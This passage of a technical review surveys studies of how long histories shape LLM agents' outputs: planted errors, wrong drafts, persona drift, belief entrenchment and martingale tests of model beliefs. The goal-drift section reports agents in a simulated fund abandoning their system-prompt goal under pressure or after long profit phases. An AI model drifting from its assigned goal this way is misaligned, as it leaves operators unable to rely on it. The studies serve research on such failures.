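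The agents' stated reasons for exiting did change with time. Craving accounted for 42.6% of exits in the first six minutes and 16.0% in the last six, when fatigue accounted for 19.7%. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that the models reproduce the way people write about waiting, or that a prompt giving the time as minute 17 makes fatigue an obvious reason to mention. They don't take the change as evidence that the models tire. Comparing an agent shown the minute-17 prompt with no earlier conversation to one that had waited through the earlier minutes would separate the effect of the clock from the effect of the history.

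## How earlier steps change later ones in long sessions

The test proposed for the waiting game, which gives an agent the same prompt after different histories, works for other tasks too. Researchers keep the current task fixed, change only the history, and see whether the next output changes. If $x$ is the current task, $Y$ the next output, and $h$ and $h'$ two histories, they compare

$$\mathbb{P}(Y\mid x,h)\quad\text{and}\quad\mathbb{P}(Y\mid x,h').$$

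In recorded sessions, one history often contains more errors than another because its task was harder. The researchers rule out this explanation by choosing the histories themselves. For the hypothetical agent that errs more once its context contains a mistake, planting one mistake before a correct step, with nothing else changed, would raise the chance of an error at the next step from 5% to 30%.

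If the two probabilities differ, the current task, or a label such as "correct", is not a sufficient state. The difference is still consistent with the chain on full contexts, where $h$ and $h'$ belong to different states and so may have different transition probabilities. The test identifies information that a smaller state would have to record.

| Possible cause | What the state must record | How to isolate it |
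|---|---|---|
| Past errors and other past actions | What the agent did, and who appears to have done it | Swap correct earlier answers for wrong ones of the same length |
| Position in the context | The number of tokens so far | Lengthen the history with error-free or neutral text |
| Instructions | The goal in force and how recently the context repeated it | Insert or remove a reminder |
| Lost facts | Anything the agent needs that has left the context | Delete the fact and keep the rest |
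| Changes in the environment | Files, accounts and other things outside the context | Change the environment under an identical context |

### Planted errors in a running total

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses a task simple enough to separate the first two causes. The prompt contains a dictionary of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The correct answer depends only on the dictionary, the previous total and the new word, so the task itself is Markov. A turn counts as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

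The main tests used Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without writing out reasoning. All but the smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake, and accuracy on individual turns fell as the conversation went on.

To find out why accuracy falls over long sessions, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower than at turn 1, so position in the context matters by itself. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as they raised the share of errors, an effect they call self-conditioning.

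Model size changed only one of the two effects. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfectly accurate at turn 100 when the history was correct, but errors planted in the history still lowered their accuracy.

The scoring rule would mark a turn wrong if the model noticed an old mistake and silently corrected the total. This probably explains little of the effect, because correcting the total at turn 100 means adding up to 100 numbers at once, and without written reasoning even the largest models failed when they had to add more than about six.

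When Qwen3 models could reason before answering, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning makes models try to complete the task rather than continue the pattern of the text. They also note that the history no longer contained the models' earlier reasoning, and that the models didn't refer to their earlier answers.

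Deleting old turns helped models that don't reason. For Gemma3 12B, accuracy improved as the researchers shortened the window of recent turns it could see. This works here because the task needs nothing older than the last total. Asking models to recheck their earlier totals worked less well. It helped Gemma3 at first but filled the context sooner, and it hardly changed the results of the Qwen3 reasoning models.

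### A failed attempt at the same question

Reasoning models are much less robust when the error concerns the question they are working on. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models one or two wrong solutions to a problem, told them to check each one, and asked for a new solution. The wrong solutions were real attempts by strong open-weight models. Cheng and colleagues kept only problems that these strong models sometimes solved and sometimes failed, and sampled 16 answers to each problem. The problems came from eight sets covering mathematics, science, general knowledge, code and puzzles.

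The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 132 GPQA science questions and 653 Game of 24 puzzles, in which the player has to make 24 from four given numbers.

| Model | GPQA, no draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts | Game of 24, no draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 58.2 | 35.7 | 31.9 | 77.3 | 56.9 | 57.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.0 | 16.9 | 13.2 | 78.3 | 41.6 | 39.3 |
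| Nemotron-32B | 66.8 | 49.4 | 37.2 | 79.5 | 56.7 | 51.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 57.6 | 34.2 | 23.3 | 78.5 | 43.4 | 25.5 |

Cheng and colleagues summarise the typical loss as 10–20%, but one wrong draft lowered these models' scores by 17 to 37 percentage points. The scores of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro changed much less after one wrong draft, ranging from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 1 on four sets of competition mathematics. These sets had only 10 to 21 problems each, and the study didn't test the three models on the other tasks.

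Qwen3 models appear in both studies, with opposite results, probably because the earlier errors differ in how relevant they are to the current task. In the running-total task, each turn brings a new word, and a reasoning model can answer it without looking at how earlier additions went. In the second study, the context contains a failed solution to the same problem, and the prompt includes an instruction to read it closely. The first experiment therefore doesn't show that reasoning models ignore past errors in general. An agent debugging a program is closer to the second experiment, because its context contains its own failed attempts at the same bug.

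Drafts also influence answers in the Game of 24, where each solution is a tree of arithmetic operations. The distance between two solutions can be measured by counting the edits needed to turn one tree into the other. By this measure, answers written after seeing a wrong draft were closer to that draft than answers written from scratch. A model that tracks only whether an error has occurred can't capture this effect, because the next answer depends on which error it was.

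Even when the model was told that the draft was wrong, scores fell well below the no-draft level on most benchmarks, with general knowledge as the exception. Cheng and colleagues then looked only at responses in which the model had correctly judged the draft to be wrong. In these responses, the Nemotron models recovered part of the loss and sometimes beat their no-draft scores, while GPT-OSS-20B remained far below its own. This selection favours good responses, so GPT-OSS-20B's low scores are more informative than the Nemotron models' recovery.

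In another experiment, GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its own latest answer. Its accuracy fell from round to round, while a majority vote among independent answers improved with more answers. Each round's context held only the question and the previous attempt, so the attempts at any one question formed a first-order Markov chain even though accuracy fell.

Training can weaken the influence of wrong drafts. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B to start from scratch after finding a mistake in a draft. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, its score with one wrong draft rose from 17.5% to 40.6%, compared with 51.9% without a draft. The gain on three other competition sets was 2 to 7 points. But the trained model made worse use of correct drafts.

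### Errors made while using tools

Neither experiment involved an environment. Sinha and colleagues looked for the same pattern in annotated failures from three agent benchmarks. They judged that roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (general assistant tasks), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household chores) resembled self-conditioning. These judgments came from reading the failed runs, and a hard task may also cause repeated errors.

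*The Cost of Failure* (2026) tests that objection experimentally. It measures the share of an agent's history made up of failed actions and the resulting error messages. Agents with a larger share succeeded less often in several domains. In ALFWorld, the researchers also resumed matched runs from the same environment state, with the same number of actions left, and found that the error text itself affected the outcome. This share is another running measure that one could add to a small Markov state.

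Agents may also learn from past errors. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined errors that followed an earlier error the agent had recovered from. Agents recovered without help from 56.8% of these later errors. The rate was 76.0% when the two errors were of the same type and 47.5% when they were not. For pairs of the same type, 79.4% of the later recoveries took no more steps than the earlier recovery.

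This could be learning within the session, but differences in difficulty between error types could produce the same numbers. If some types of error are easy to fix, many pairs of same-type errors will be easy ones, and the agent will usually recover from the second error whether or not it learned anything from the first recovery. Giving the agent the same second error with and without the first recovery in its context would distinguish the two explanations.

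Whether an agent corrects an error also depends on who appears to have made it. In *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), researchers took a wrong claim from an agent's own reasoning and presented it, word for word, as coming from the user, a tool or a memory store. Agents rarely corrected the claim when it appeared as their own thought, but did so much more often when it seemed to come from outside. The study counted only explicit corrections, and agents often reached the right answer without mentioning the mistake. Changing the apparent author therefore led agents to point out more errors but didn't improve their final accuracy. Whether a model's state must record the apparent author depends on whether the model is meant to predict explicit corrections or final accuracy.

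### ContextEcho's long coding sessions

A history can change an agent's manner even if it contains no planted errors. Ding and colleagues cut their 9,643-step session at 12 positions and gave 23 models from ten organisations the text before each cut. They then asked five questions about the model as a programmer, including one about its favourite programming language. After neutral filler, models tended to reply that they have no preferences. After the session text, one chose Python because "the feedback loop is instant". The drift gap at position $t$ is

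$$\Delta_t=\bar J_t^{\text{filler}}-\bar J_t^{\text{session}},$$

where $\bar J$ is the average of the 0-to-3 ratings for keeping the usual assistant manner. A positive gap indicates drift.

The gap, averaged over positions, was at least 0.30 in 17 of the 23 models. Among the 22 models tested at every position, it ranged from −0.15 for Cohere's Command R7B to +0.83 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Nvidia's Nemotron Super 120B. On simple factual questions, such as 7 times 8, 21 of the 22 models tested showed no gap.

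A small gap in the ratings on these questions doesn't mean that the history had no effect. Claude Opus 4.1 had a gap of −0.05, but its typical reply to a request for a single shell command was 7 to 10 times as long after session text as after filler in each of three sessions.

The gap also appeared at different times. Ding and colleagues measured four Anthropic models at closely spaced early steps, with 25 replies for each kind of history at each step.

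| Agent step | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.64 | −0.08 |
| 25 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.80 | −0.08 |
| 100 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 1.00 | −0.24 |
| 500 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.12 |
| 1,500 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.12 |

The 95% intervals extend up to about half a point either way, so the exact step at which a gap first appears is uncertain. Still, Sonnet 4.5 had a clear gap after one step, Sonnet 4.6 had one by step 25, and Opus 4.1 never developed one.

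Across all 57 sessions, with Claude Sonnet 5 as the main model, the gap was present at the first checkpoint and did not grow. It was on average 0.04 points larger in the first third of a session than in the last. Most of these measurements used a fixed-size window, but a smaller test with untruncated histories found a change of +0.01 from beginning to end (95% interval −0.17 to +0.18).

In two controls, Ding and colleagues shuffled the session text or replaced it with text from an unrelated session. Each change moved this score by less than 0.02 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. A state for this score could therefore consist mostly of the model's identity and the fact that the context contains real agent work, with little record of what happened or in what order. A planted mistake in a calculation is different because its content affects the next answer.

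The size of the effect in the 57 sessions is much less certain than its shape. Sonnet 5's average gap was +0.165 with the main judge model, but it ranged from −0.116 to +0.166 across five judges, and their consensus was +0.037, about 1% of the scale. The ranking of models was more consistent, with larger gaps for Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 than for Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 under every judge. Newer models aren't uniformly steadier. In September 2026, the gap was +1.20 for Claude Opus 5, +0.16 for Fable 5.1 and +0.01 for GPT-6.

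Compaction had almost no effect on average. Over 169 compactions, the gap changed by −0.03 (95% interval −0.074 to +0.019), within the 0.08 margin the researchers had set in advance for "no meaningful change". In the 9,643-step session, the measurement after each compaction came 100 steps later, when the context already contained new session text. The gap appears quickly in some models, so compaction could have removed it briefly and the measurement would have missed the change. The result also covers only the agent's manner, not whether the summary kept the facts the agent needed.

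A larger limitation is that most of the models were reading a transcript from another model. The 9,643-step session came from Claude Code running Sonnet 4.5, and all 23 models received it as finished text. Ding and colleagues state that drift produced by a model's own actions remains untested for all of them. In a live session, a model whose manner has shifted writes the next part of the history in that manner, which could reinforce the shift. A fixed transcript leaves out this feedback, so drift could still build up in working agents even though it didn't in these tests.

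*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) reports often-quoted figures showing steady deterioration in 847 simulated workflows, which modelled the "behavioral characteristics" of GPT-4 and two Claude models. In the simulation, drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions and accelerated with time, and task success fell by 42%, from 87.3% to 50.6%. These results follow from the simulation's assumptions, so they are not evidence that working agents deteriorate at this rate or that their drift accelerates.

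### Instructions and the examples that compete with them

A long history can also make an agent follow its original goal less closely. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt sets a goal, such as keeping the portfolio's carbon emissions low. Some stocks serve that goal and others serve a competing one, such as profit, so the agent's purchases show which goal it is following.

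If $\phi_b$ is the share of the available budget that the agent invests in line with its goal in an undisturbed baseline run, and $\phi_e$ the share in the test run, the drift score is

$$\mathrm{GD}_{\text{actions}}=\max(\phi_b-\phi_e,\,0).$$

An agent that invests 80% of its budget correctly in the baseline and 60% in the test scores 0.2. A second score measures failure to act, which here means keeping stocks the agent should have sold. Because neither score can fall below zero, chance differences between runs can only raise the averages.

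In one experiment, an agent received emails and news articles pressing it towards a competing goal for 30 simulated quarters. Drift scores reached 0.51 to 0.93 when the agent had a plainly worded goal of maximising profit, and 0.25 to 0.37 when its goal was to minimise emissions. Adding a one-sentence instruction to pursue only the assigned goal lowered the scores significantly in every case.

That sentence was not enough when the agent had to change course. In the harder experiment, the agent's instructions were to pursue profit for a while and then return to reducing emissions. For most agents, a longer profit phase led to more profit-seeking afterwards. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a phase of 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, but after the longest phase (64 quarters), it often failed to sell them when it was also under pressure, with a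 score of 0.72.

Arike and colleagues then changed one part of the history at a time:

1. They replaced the profit phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Drift was much lower in almost every case, so distance from the original instruction was not the main cause.
2. They kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies and tool calls with a meaningless sentence. Agents did worse as the number of such replies grew, which suggests that they were copying the pattern. Most of the correlations with the original drift were not statistically significant.
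3. They exchanged histories between models. GPT-4o mini drifted less after reading Claude 3.5 Sonnet's profit phase than after its own, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted more after reading GPT-4o mini's. Most of these differences were not significant either.
4. They emptied the context but left the system prompt and the portfolio as they were. Drift no longer increased with the length of the profit phase.

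The fourth change separates the effect of the context from that of the environment more cleanly than any other experiment here. The agent still owned all the stocks it had bought in the profit phase, but the record of buying them was gone from its context, and the length of the phase no longer had an effect. For this kind of drift, the state has to include the number of examples of the old behaviour in the context, because the portfolio alone would not predict the drift.

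A follow-up, *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), found that more recent agents resisted direct pressure well in the same kind of trading simulation, but often drifted the same way as a weaker agent when given its history. A test that uses only an agent's own, mostly correct history could therefore miss a weakness that appears when the agent takes over another's work. Results from a simulated emergency room suggest that the effect depends heavily on the environment.

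Recent instructions can counteract a long history. Ding and colleagues inserted a short exchange of about 78 tokens that reminded the model it is an AI assistant and demonstrated the reply format they wanted. Sonnet 5's average rating rose from 1.54 to 2.91 out of 3. Exchanges with the same structure but unrelated content, such as unit conversions, raised it to between 1.90 and 2.16, so part of the gain came from the interruption rather than the reminder's content. Two sessions of equal length can therefore produce very different next replies if only one contains a recent reminder.

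### Lost facts and changes outside the context

Removing history hurts an agent when the history contains facts it needs. Ding and colleagues also cut a session at 25 points where the agent was about to call a tool, and checked how closely a model's next call matched the recorded one. Sonnet 4.6 matched the details of the call better when given the session's own recent text than when given equally long text from an unrelated session, by 0.15 points on average. The advantage was 0.32 where the recent text concerned the same kind of task as the call and 0.02 where it did not. Only 17 cut points gave a usable comparison for this model. Counting missing or unreadable calls as complete mismatches lowers the average advantage to 0.11, which is no longer statistically significant.

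Even a complete context can be out of date. *State Drift in Language-Conditioned Autonomous Agents* (2026) compares an agent's written notes with the true state of its environment. The discrepancy is the share of true facts that are missing or wrong in the notes, so two wrong facts out of five give a discrepancy of 0.4. In one of two small text-based tasks, a resource could become unavailable without the agent seeing it. In both tasks, the discrepancy appeared early, persisted, and preceded failure. An agent with room for more text did no better.

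The paper's experiments support a narrower claim than its conclusion that natural language is a structurally weak way to store an agent's state. More room can't help an agent remember a change it never observed, and notes kept in a table or database would have been just as wrong. The agent acts on $C_t$ while the outcome depends on $E_t$, so the only remedy is to look at $E_t$ again. The study also used a single small model, Gemma 2B, and success never varied between runs, so it can't show how much discrepancy an agent can tolerate.

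This bears on the advice to delete errors from an agent's history. Suppose an agent has overwritten the wrong file. There are then two things to vary separately:

| | File still damaged | File restored |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the context | The agent can find out what to repair, but may repeat the mistake | The agent may try to repair something that works |
| Error deleted from the context | The agent has no reason to look for damage | The agent is in the position of one that never made the mistake |

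The planted-error experiments with no environment vary only the agent's record, since there is nothing to damage. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) varies the record and the environment independently, and its main result is in its title. Emptying the context stopped goal drift in the trading simulation because the prompt still told the agent to sell the unwanted stocks, and the agent could still inspect the portfolio. But an agent that has damaged a file and lost the record of the damage may have no instruction to repair the file and no reason to check it.

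## Whether a model's beliefs move like a fair game

A debugging agent may begin a session by giving a 30% probability to the claim that the bug is in the parser, then revise that probability after every test. In this section, a belief is the probability that a model assigns to a claim or states for it. Because a belief is a number between 0 and 1, it could be a martingale, unlike a context or a behaviour label, and for an ideal reasoner it must be one.

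### The proof, and its limits

A Bayesian reasoner has a probability for every combination of claim and evidence, and updates by conditioning on what it observes. Let $A$ be a fixed claim, $H_t$ the evidence up to step $t$, and $b_t=\mathbb{P}(A\mid H_t)$ the belief. The expected next belief is an average over everything the reasoner might observe next:

$$\mathbb{E}[b_{t+1}\mid H_t]=\sum_x \mathbb{P}(x\mid H_t)\,\mathbb{P}(A\mid H_t,x)=\sum_x\mathbb{P}(A,x\mid H_t)=b_t .$$

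The last step holds because exactly one of the possible observations will occur. Informally, if a reasoner expected its belief to rise, it would have raised it already.

Suppose the reasoner believes with probability 0.30 that the bug is in the parser, and a test fails with probability 0.8 if the bug is there and 0.2 if it is elsewhere. The reasoner expects a failure with probability $0.3\times0.8+0.7\times0.2=0.38$. A failure would raise the belief to $0.24/0.38=0.63$, and a pass would lower it to $0.06/0.62=0.10$. Weighted by 0.38 and 0.62, these two values average to the original 0.30. The proof requires the claim to stay the same throughout, so it doesn't cover "The next test will pass", which is about a different test at every step.

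The average uses the reasoner's own probability of a failure, which may be wrong. If the test environment is broken and 90% of tests fail regardless of where the bug is, the belief after one test averages $0.9\times0.63+0.1\times0.10=0.58$, and after many tests it approaches 1. This happens even though the reasoner applies Bayes' rule correctly at every step, so steady movement in a recorded belief can come from a wrong model of the world as well as from faulty updating.

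A single large change in a model's belief does not show that the model violates the martingale property. Among fair-game beliefs that start at 0.30, up to a third may reach 0.90. (If a share $f$ of them did, and we froze each belief when it got there, the average would be at least $0.9f$. The average has to stay at 0.30, so $f$ is at most 1/3.) *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes an agent that revises a stated probability at each step as search results come in. Two runs of such an agent on the same question could find different evidence and end at very different probabilities, even if the agent were a perfect Bayesian. Only an average over many runs or many questions can provide evidence against the martingale property.

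### The Pólya urn

A fair game can also make early accidents permanent. The standard example is the Pólya urn, which starts with one red ball and one blue ball. At each step someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour. With $r$ red balls among $N$, the expected share of red after the next draw is

$$\frac rN\cdot\frac{r+1}{N+1}+\Big(1-\frac rN\Big)\frac{r}{N+1}=\frac rN ,$$

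so the share of red is a martingale.

The first draw moves the share of red balls from 0.5 to either 0.67 or 0.33, while the hundredth moves it by less than 0.01 because the urn already holds 101 balls. If the first three draws are all red, which happens with probability $\frac12\times\frac23\times\frac34=\frac14$, the urn then has four red balls and one blue. The chance that red remains the majority in the long run is now $1-0.5^4$, or 94%, even though red and blue were equally likely at the start.

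If an agent had two ways of writing tests and chose between them in proportion to how often each appeared in its context, its sessions would behave like Pólya urns. Some would settle at 90% of one style and others at 20%, even though no step had any predictable drift. This kind of behavioural drift is large and lasting, and it cannot be forecast from the start of the session.

The urn's probabilities are exactly those of a Bayesian who watches tosses of a coin and initially considers every possible bias equally likely. After $h$ heads in $n$ tosses, the Bayesian predicts heads with probability $(h+1)/(n+2)$. This prediction settles because it approaches the coin's true bias. The urn's share also settles, even though the urn produces its own draws and has no true bias to approach. A language model reading its own earlier output may be in either position, and we can't tell which from the path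 of its predictions.

### Doob's convergence theorem

The urn settles because it has to. The mathematician Joseph Doob proved that a martingale whose values stay within fixed bounds converges, with probability 1, to some limit $X_\infty$, and that

$$X_n=\mathbb{E}[X_\infty\mid H_n]\quad\text{for every } n .$$

A belief that moves like a fair game can't keep swinging between 0.4 and 0.6 forever. If it did, a gambler could buy a ticket at 0.4 and sell it at 0.6 on every swing. She would gain 0.2 each time and could lose at most 0.4 on the last ticket, so her expected winnings would grow without limit, which is impossible in a fair game.

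The theorem doesn't guarantee that the limit is correct or that it is the same in every run. It also requires the bounds. For example, a score that moves by $+1$ or $-1$ with each flip of a fair coin is an unbounded martingale, and it never settles.

The martingale property also limits how much a belief can move in a finite session. Successive changes of a martingale are uncorrelated, so their expected squares add up to the variance of the final value, which is at most 0.25 for a belief that starts at 0.5. A change of 0.1 contributes 0.01 to this sum, so on average such a belief can change by 0.1 or more at most 25 times, whether the session has 100 steps or 10,000. If an agent's stated confidence changes by ten points every few steps throughout long sessions, it can't be a martingale under the agent's own predictions.

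### Falck and colleagues' test

The first direct test on language models came from Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*. They studied in-context learning, in which a model infers a pattern from examples in its prompt. Their condition concerns predictions about data $Z_1,Z_2,\dots$ whose order carries no information, such as coin tosses. For every $k$,

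$$p(Z_{n+1}=z\mid z_1,\dots,z_n)=p(Z_{n+k}=z\mid z_1,\dots,z_n).$$

Suppose a model has seen 50 tosses of a coin and gives heads a probability of 60% on the next one. It then generates the next 25 tosses itself and predicts toss 76. Each generated sequence will change the prediction, but the average prediction over many sequences should still be 60%, because the model has learned nothing new about the coin. If the average moves, the model has, in effect, created evidence from its own predictions. Falck and colleagues call this "introspective hallucination".

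This design avoids the problem of the broken test environment. The model draws the new data from its own predictions, so those predictions are right by construction and can't explain a drift.

They ran three experiments with synthetic data on models including Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, though not every experiment used every model. In most of them, the model was given a list of $n$ observations, with $n$ between 20 and 100, and generated 200 continuations of $m$ values each.

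| Experiment | Data in the prompt | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Coin | Tosses with a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of a 1 | Short continuations mostly pass, longer ones fail more often |
| Bell curve | Numbers with mean −1, 0 or 1 and variance 1 | With mean −1, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly fails |
| Patients | Records in words; the disease has a 70% chance with fever and 30% without | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 deviate from the Bayesian reference |

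One statistic is the average of the first half of each continuation minus the average of the second half. Another averages $x_i\,(x_{i+1}-x_{i+k})$ over positions and continuations, where $x_i$ is the $i$th invented value, to test whether a value is related more closely to the next value than to the value $k$ places later. Both statistics should be close to zero. To decide how close, Falck and colleagues computed the same statistics for a simulated Bayesian and checked whether the model's statistics fell within the middle 95% of the simulated values. For the coin, this Bayesian started with every bias equally likely, so its predictions followed a Pólya urn.

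A third statistic measures how much the continuations differ from one another, which indicates how unsure the model is about the coin's bias. This spread should shrink at a known rate as the prompt gets longer, but it shrank too slowly for Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 was also overconfident when it had seen little data.

The contrast between short and long continuations matters most for agents. After 50 tosses, the statistics for continuations of 25 values mostly stayed within the Bayesian range, with GPT-4 as the main exception. More of them fell outside it when the continuations were 100 values long. In a further check, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B received 100 tosses in the prompt and generated 1,000 more. The violations were even larger, and the generated tosses kept drifting towards 1.

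Falck and colleagues suggest that a longer continuation gives a model more chances to depart from the Bayesian rule. If the model has a small chance $p$ of departing at each step, the chance of at least one departure within $m$ steps is $1-(1-p)^m$. For $p=0.01$, that is 22% after 25 steps and 63% after 100. A weak drift is also easier to detect over a longer continuation, so passing a test over 25 steps is poor evidence that a model would pass over 1,000.

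The models are old now, and the two instruction-tuned ones (trained to follow requests), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, generally did worst. Passing would not prove that a model is Bayesian, because the martingale condition is necessary but not sufficient. But the failures are hard to dismiss, because GPT-3.5 violated a basic constraint even on the bell-curve data, where it passed the main checks. A Bayesian unsure of the mean must generate numbers with a variance above 1, and GPT-3.5's numbers had a variance of 0.71.

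### A reply about the order of examples

*LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* (Chlon, Khamis and colleagues, 2025) disputes the conclusion more than the result. Its revised version accepts that language models are not exact Bayesians but argues that this failure adds little to their prediction loss. A sequence predictor's loss is $-\log q(y)$ when it gave probability $q(y)$ to the outcome $y$, and its expected extra loss compared with a Bayesian is the sum of the KL divergences between their predictions.

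Part of that cost comes from the order of the examples, which a Bayesian would ignore. Let $b$ be the Bayesian prediction, $q^g$ the model's prediction when it reads the examples in order $g$, and $\bar q$ the average of $q^g$ over orders. Chlon and colleagues show that

$$\mathbb{E}_g\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(b\,\|\,q^g)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(b\,\|\,\bar q)+J,\qquad J\ge 0 .$$

For instance, if the right prediction is 50% and the model predicts 60% for half the orders and 40% for the rest, its average prediction is correct, but $J$ is 0.029 bits. A model can therefore be Bayesian "in expectation" without being Bayesian on any actual prompt.

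The measured costs were small. After 256 coin tosses, the predictions of Qwen2.5 7B cost 0.020 bits more than the Bayesian's, and those of the 14B version 0.011 bits more. (Both figures are for a slightly adjusted prediction, with 1% of the probability spread evenly over the possible answers.)

Chlon and colleagues trace the order effects to positional encoding, the signal that gives a transformer each token's place in the text. When they restarted the position numbers at each example, the variation between orders fell by a factor of 21, although predictions became slightly worse. They also trained small transformers from scratch. Those with any of four common encodings were sensitive to order. One with no encoding was not, to within rounding error, but they had designed it so that order could not matter without an encoding. A standard language model reads from left to right, which can make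 order matter even without an encoding, so positional encoding may not be the only source of the order effects.

The reply answers Falck and colleagues only in part. It gives good reason to think that models predict the next item in a list of real data nearly as well as a Bayesian would. But its main text doesn't repeat the tests on data that the models generate, where beliefs could still drift a lot even if each prediction is only slightly worse than a Bayesian's.

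A model that has seen 50 tosses, half of them heads, might always give heads a probability 5 percentage points higher than the Bayesian would. Near 50%, this error adds about 0.007 bits per toss to its average log loss, less than Qwen's error adds. If the model then continues the list and reads its own output, its probability of heads rises slightly with each toss on average, from 55% to about 60% after 100 invented tosses and about 70% after 1,000. The Bayesian's average probability would stay at 50%.

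Averaging over orders also doesn't help an agent, which goes through its session in one order. That order usually carries information, since a test result from before an edit means something different from one after it. Chlon and colleagues limit the averaging to cases where order is irrelevant.

Other results on the order of evidence are mixed. *Elicitation Matters* (2026) found that reordering the same evidence could change a model's final belief. Training may reduce this sensitivity to order. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026), models fine-tuned to imitate a Bayesian assistant performed just as well when the researchers shuffled the first four rounds of evidence.

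### Answering the same question again and again

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, applied the same idea to multiple-choice questions, which are closer to ordinary use than coin tosses. They told a model to answer one question many times in a row, one letter per line, with its earlier answers visible. At each line they read the exact probability of every option from the model, so they didn't need a judge or have to estimate the belief.

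On a question from CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning problems, Llama 3.1 8B's average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then levelled off. Putting five independently drawn answers into the prompt removed most of the drift. Fine-tuning the model to match its own later predictions reduced the drift further.

Falck and colleagues saw little drift early and more later, but Kim and colleagues saw the reverse. Different starting points probably explain much of the disagreement. Falck's coin experiments began with at least 20 observations in the prompt, while Kim's model began with no answers, when each new one could shift its prediction the most.

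Kim and colleagues point out that a steady average is necessary but not sufficient for a martingale. It doesn't show that the answers are accurate either. On CommonsenseQA, the answer that dominated these sequences was right 50% of the time when the model started with no earlier answers, compared with 78% when it answered the question once. A model's average will also level off if it copies whatever it said first. Less drift didn't always mean better calibration, the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies.

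### The Martingale Score

A model reasoning in prose doesn't produce a list of tosses or letters. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, a different team from the one that studied repeated questioning, therefore had a second model read the reasoning and rate, from 0 to 1, how strongly each step supports a claim. Over many questions they then regressed the change in belief on the belief before it:

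$$\Delta b=\beta_0+\beta_1\,b_{\text{prior}}+\varepsilon .$$

The Martingale Score is the estimated slope $\beta_1$. A Bayesian whose predictions are right has a slope of zero. A positive slope means that high beliefs tend to rise and low ones to fall, relative to the average change, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. For example, with $\beta_1=0.1$ and $\beta_0=-0.05$, a belief of 0.8 rises by 0.03 on average at the next step, and a belief of 0.2 falls by 0.03.

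They tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Llama 4 Scout and Maverick. The models forecast events from the prediction sites Metaculus and Polymarket, discussed opinions from r/ChangeMyView (a forum where people invite others to argue against them), and decided whether a conference should accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews. They ran each model with no special prompt, with a prompt to think critically, and with a prompt to favour its first opinion.

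The tests of chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out its steps, covered 54 settings, one for each combination of six models, three domains and three prompts. The slope was positive in 51 settings and significantly positive in 48. The three negative slopes all came from paper reviews with the prompt to favour the first opinion, even though one would expect the most entrenchment there.

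| Chain-of-thought settings | Average slope (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Forecasting | 0.037 (±0.011) |
| Paper reviews | 0.086 (±0.012) |
| r/ChangeMyView | 0.103 (±0.013) |

These slopes apply to each reasoning step, so their effect compounds. With a slope of 0.1 and no average change at 0.5, a belief of 0.60 would reach 0.66 after five steps. Asking for critical thinking barely lowered the average slope across domains, from 0.075 with no prompt to 0.072. Debate between two copies of a model arguing opposite sides did better on forecasts, where 12 of the 18 slopes were negative and none differed significantly from zero.

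He and colleagues also compared the slopes with forecast error, measured by the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Settings with slopes further from zero had higher, and therefore worse, Brier scores. For chain-of-thought forecasts, the fitted line was slightly below 0.25 at a slope of zero and above 0.25 at a slope of 0.04. The relation held when they controlled for the domain, the model, the prompt and the type of reasoning. But it is a correlation across settings, so the paper's statement that it demonstrates causality is too strong. The study also did not find the relation for paper reviews alone, which He and colleagues attribute to noise in acceptance decisions.

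### What a slope can and cannot show

Measurement noise is one worry, because the same noisy score appears on both sides of the regression. If a judge happens to rate a belief too high, the "prior" is too high and the next change is, on average, too low. For a perfect fair game with independent errors of variance $\sigma^2$, the estimated slope tends to

$$\frac{-\sigma^2}{\mathrm{Var}(b)+\sigma^2}.$$

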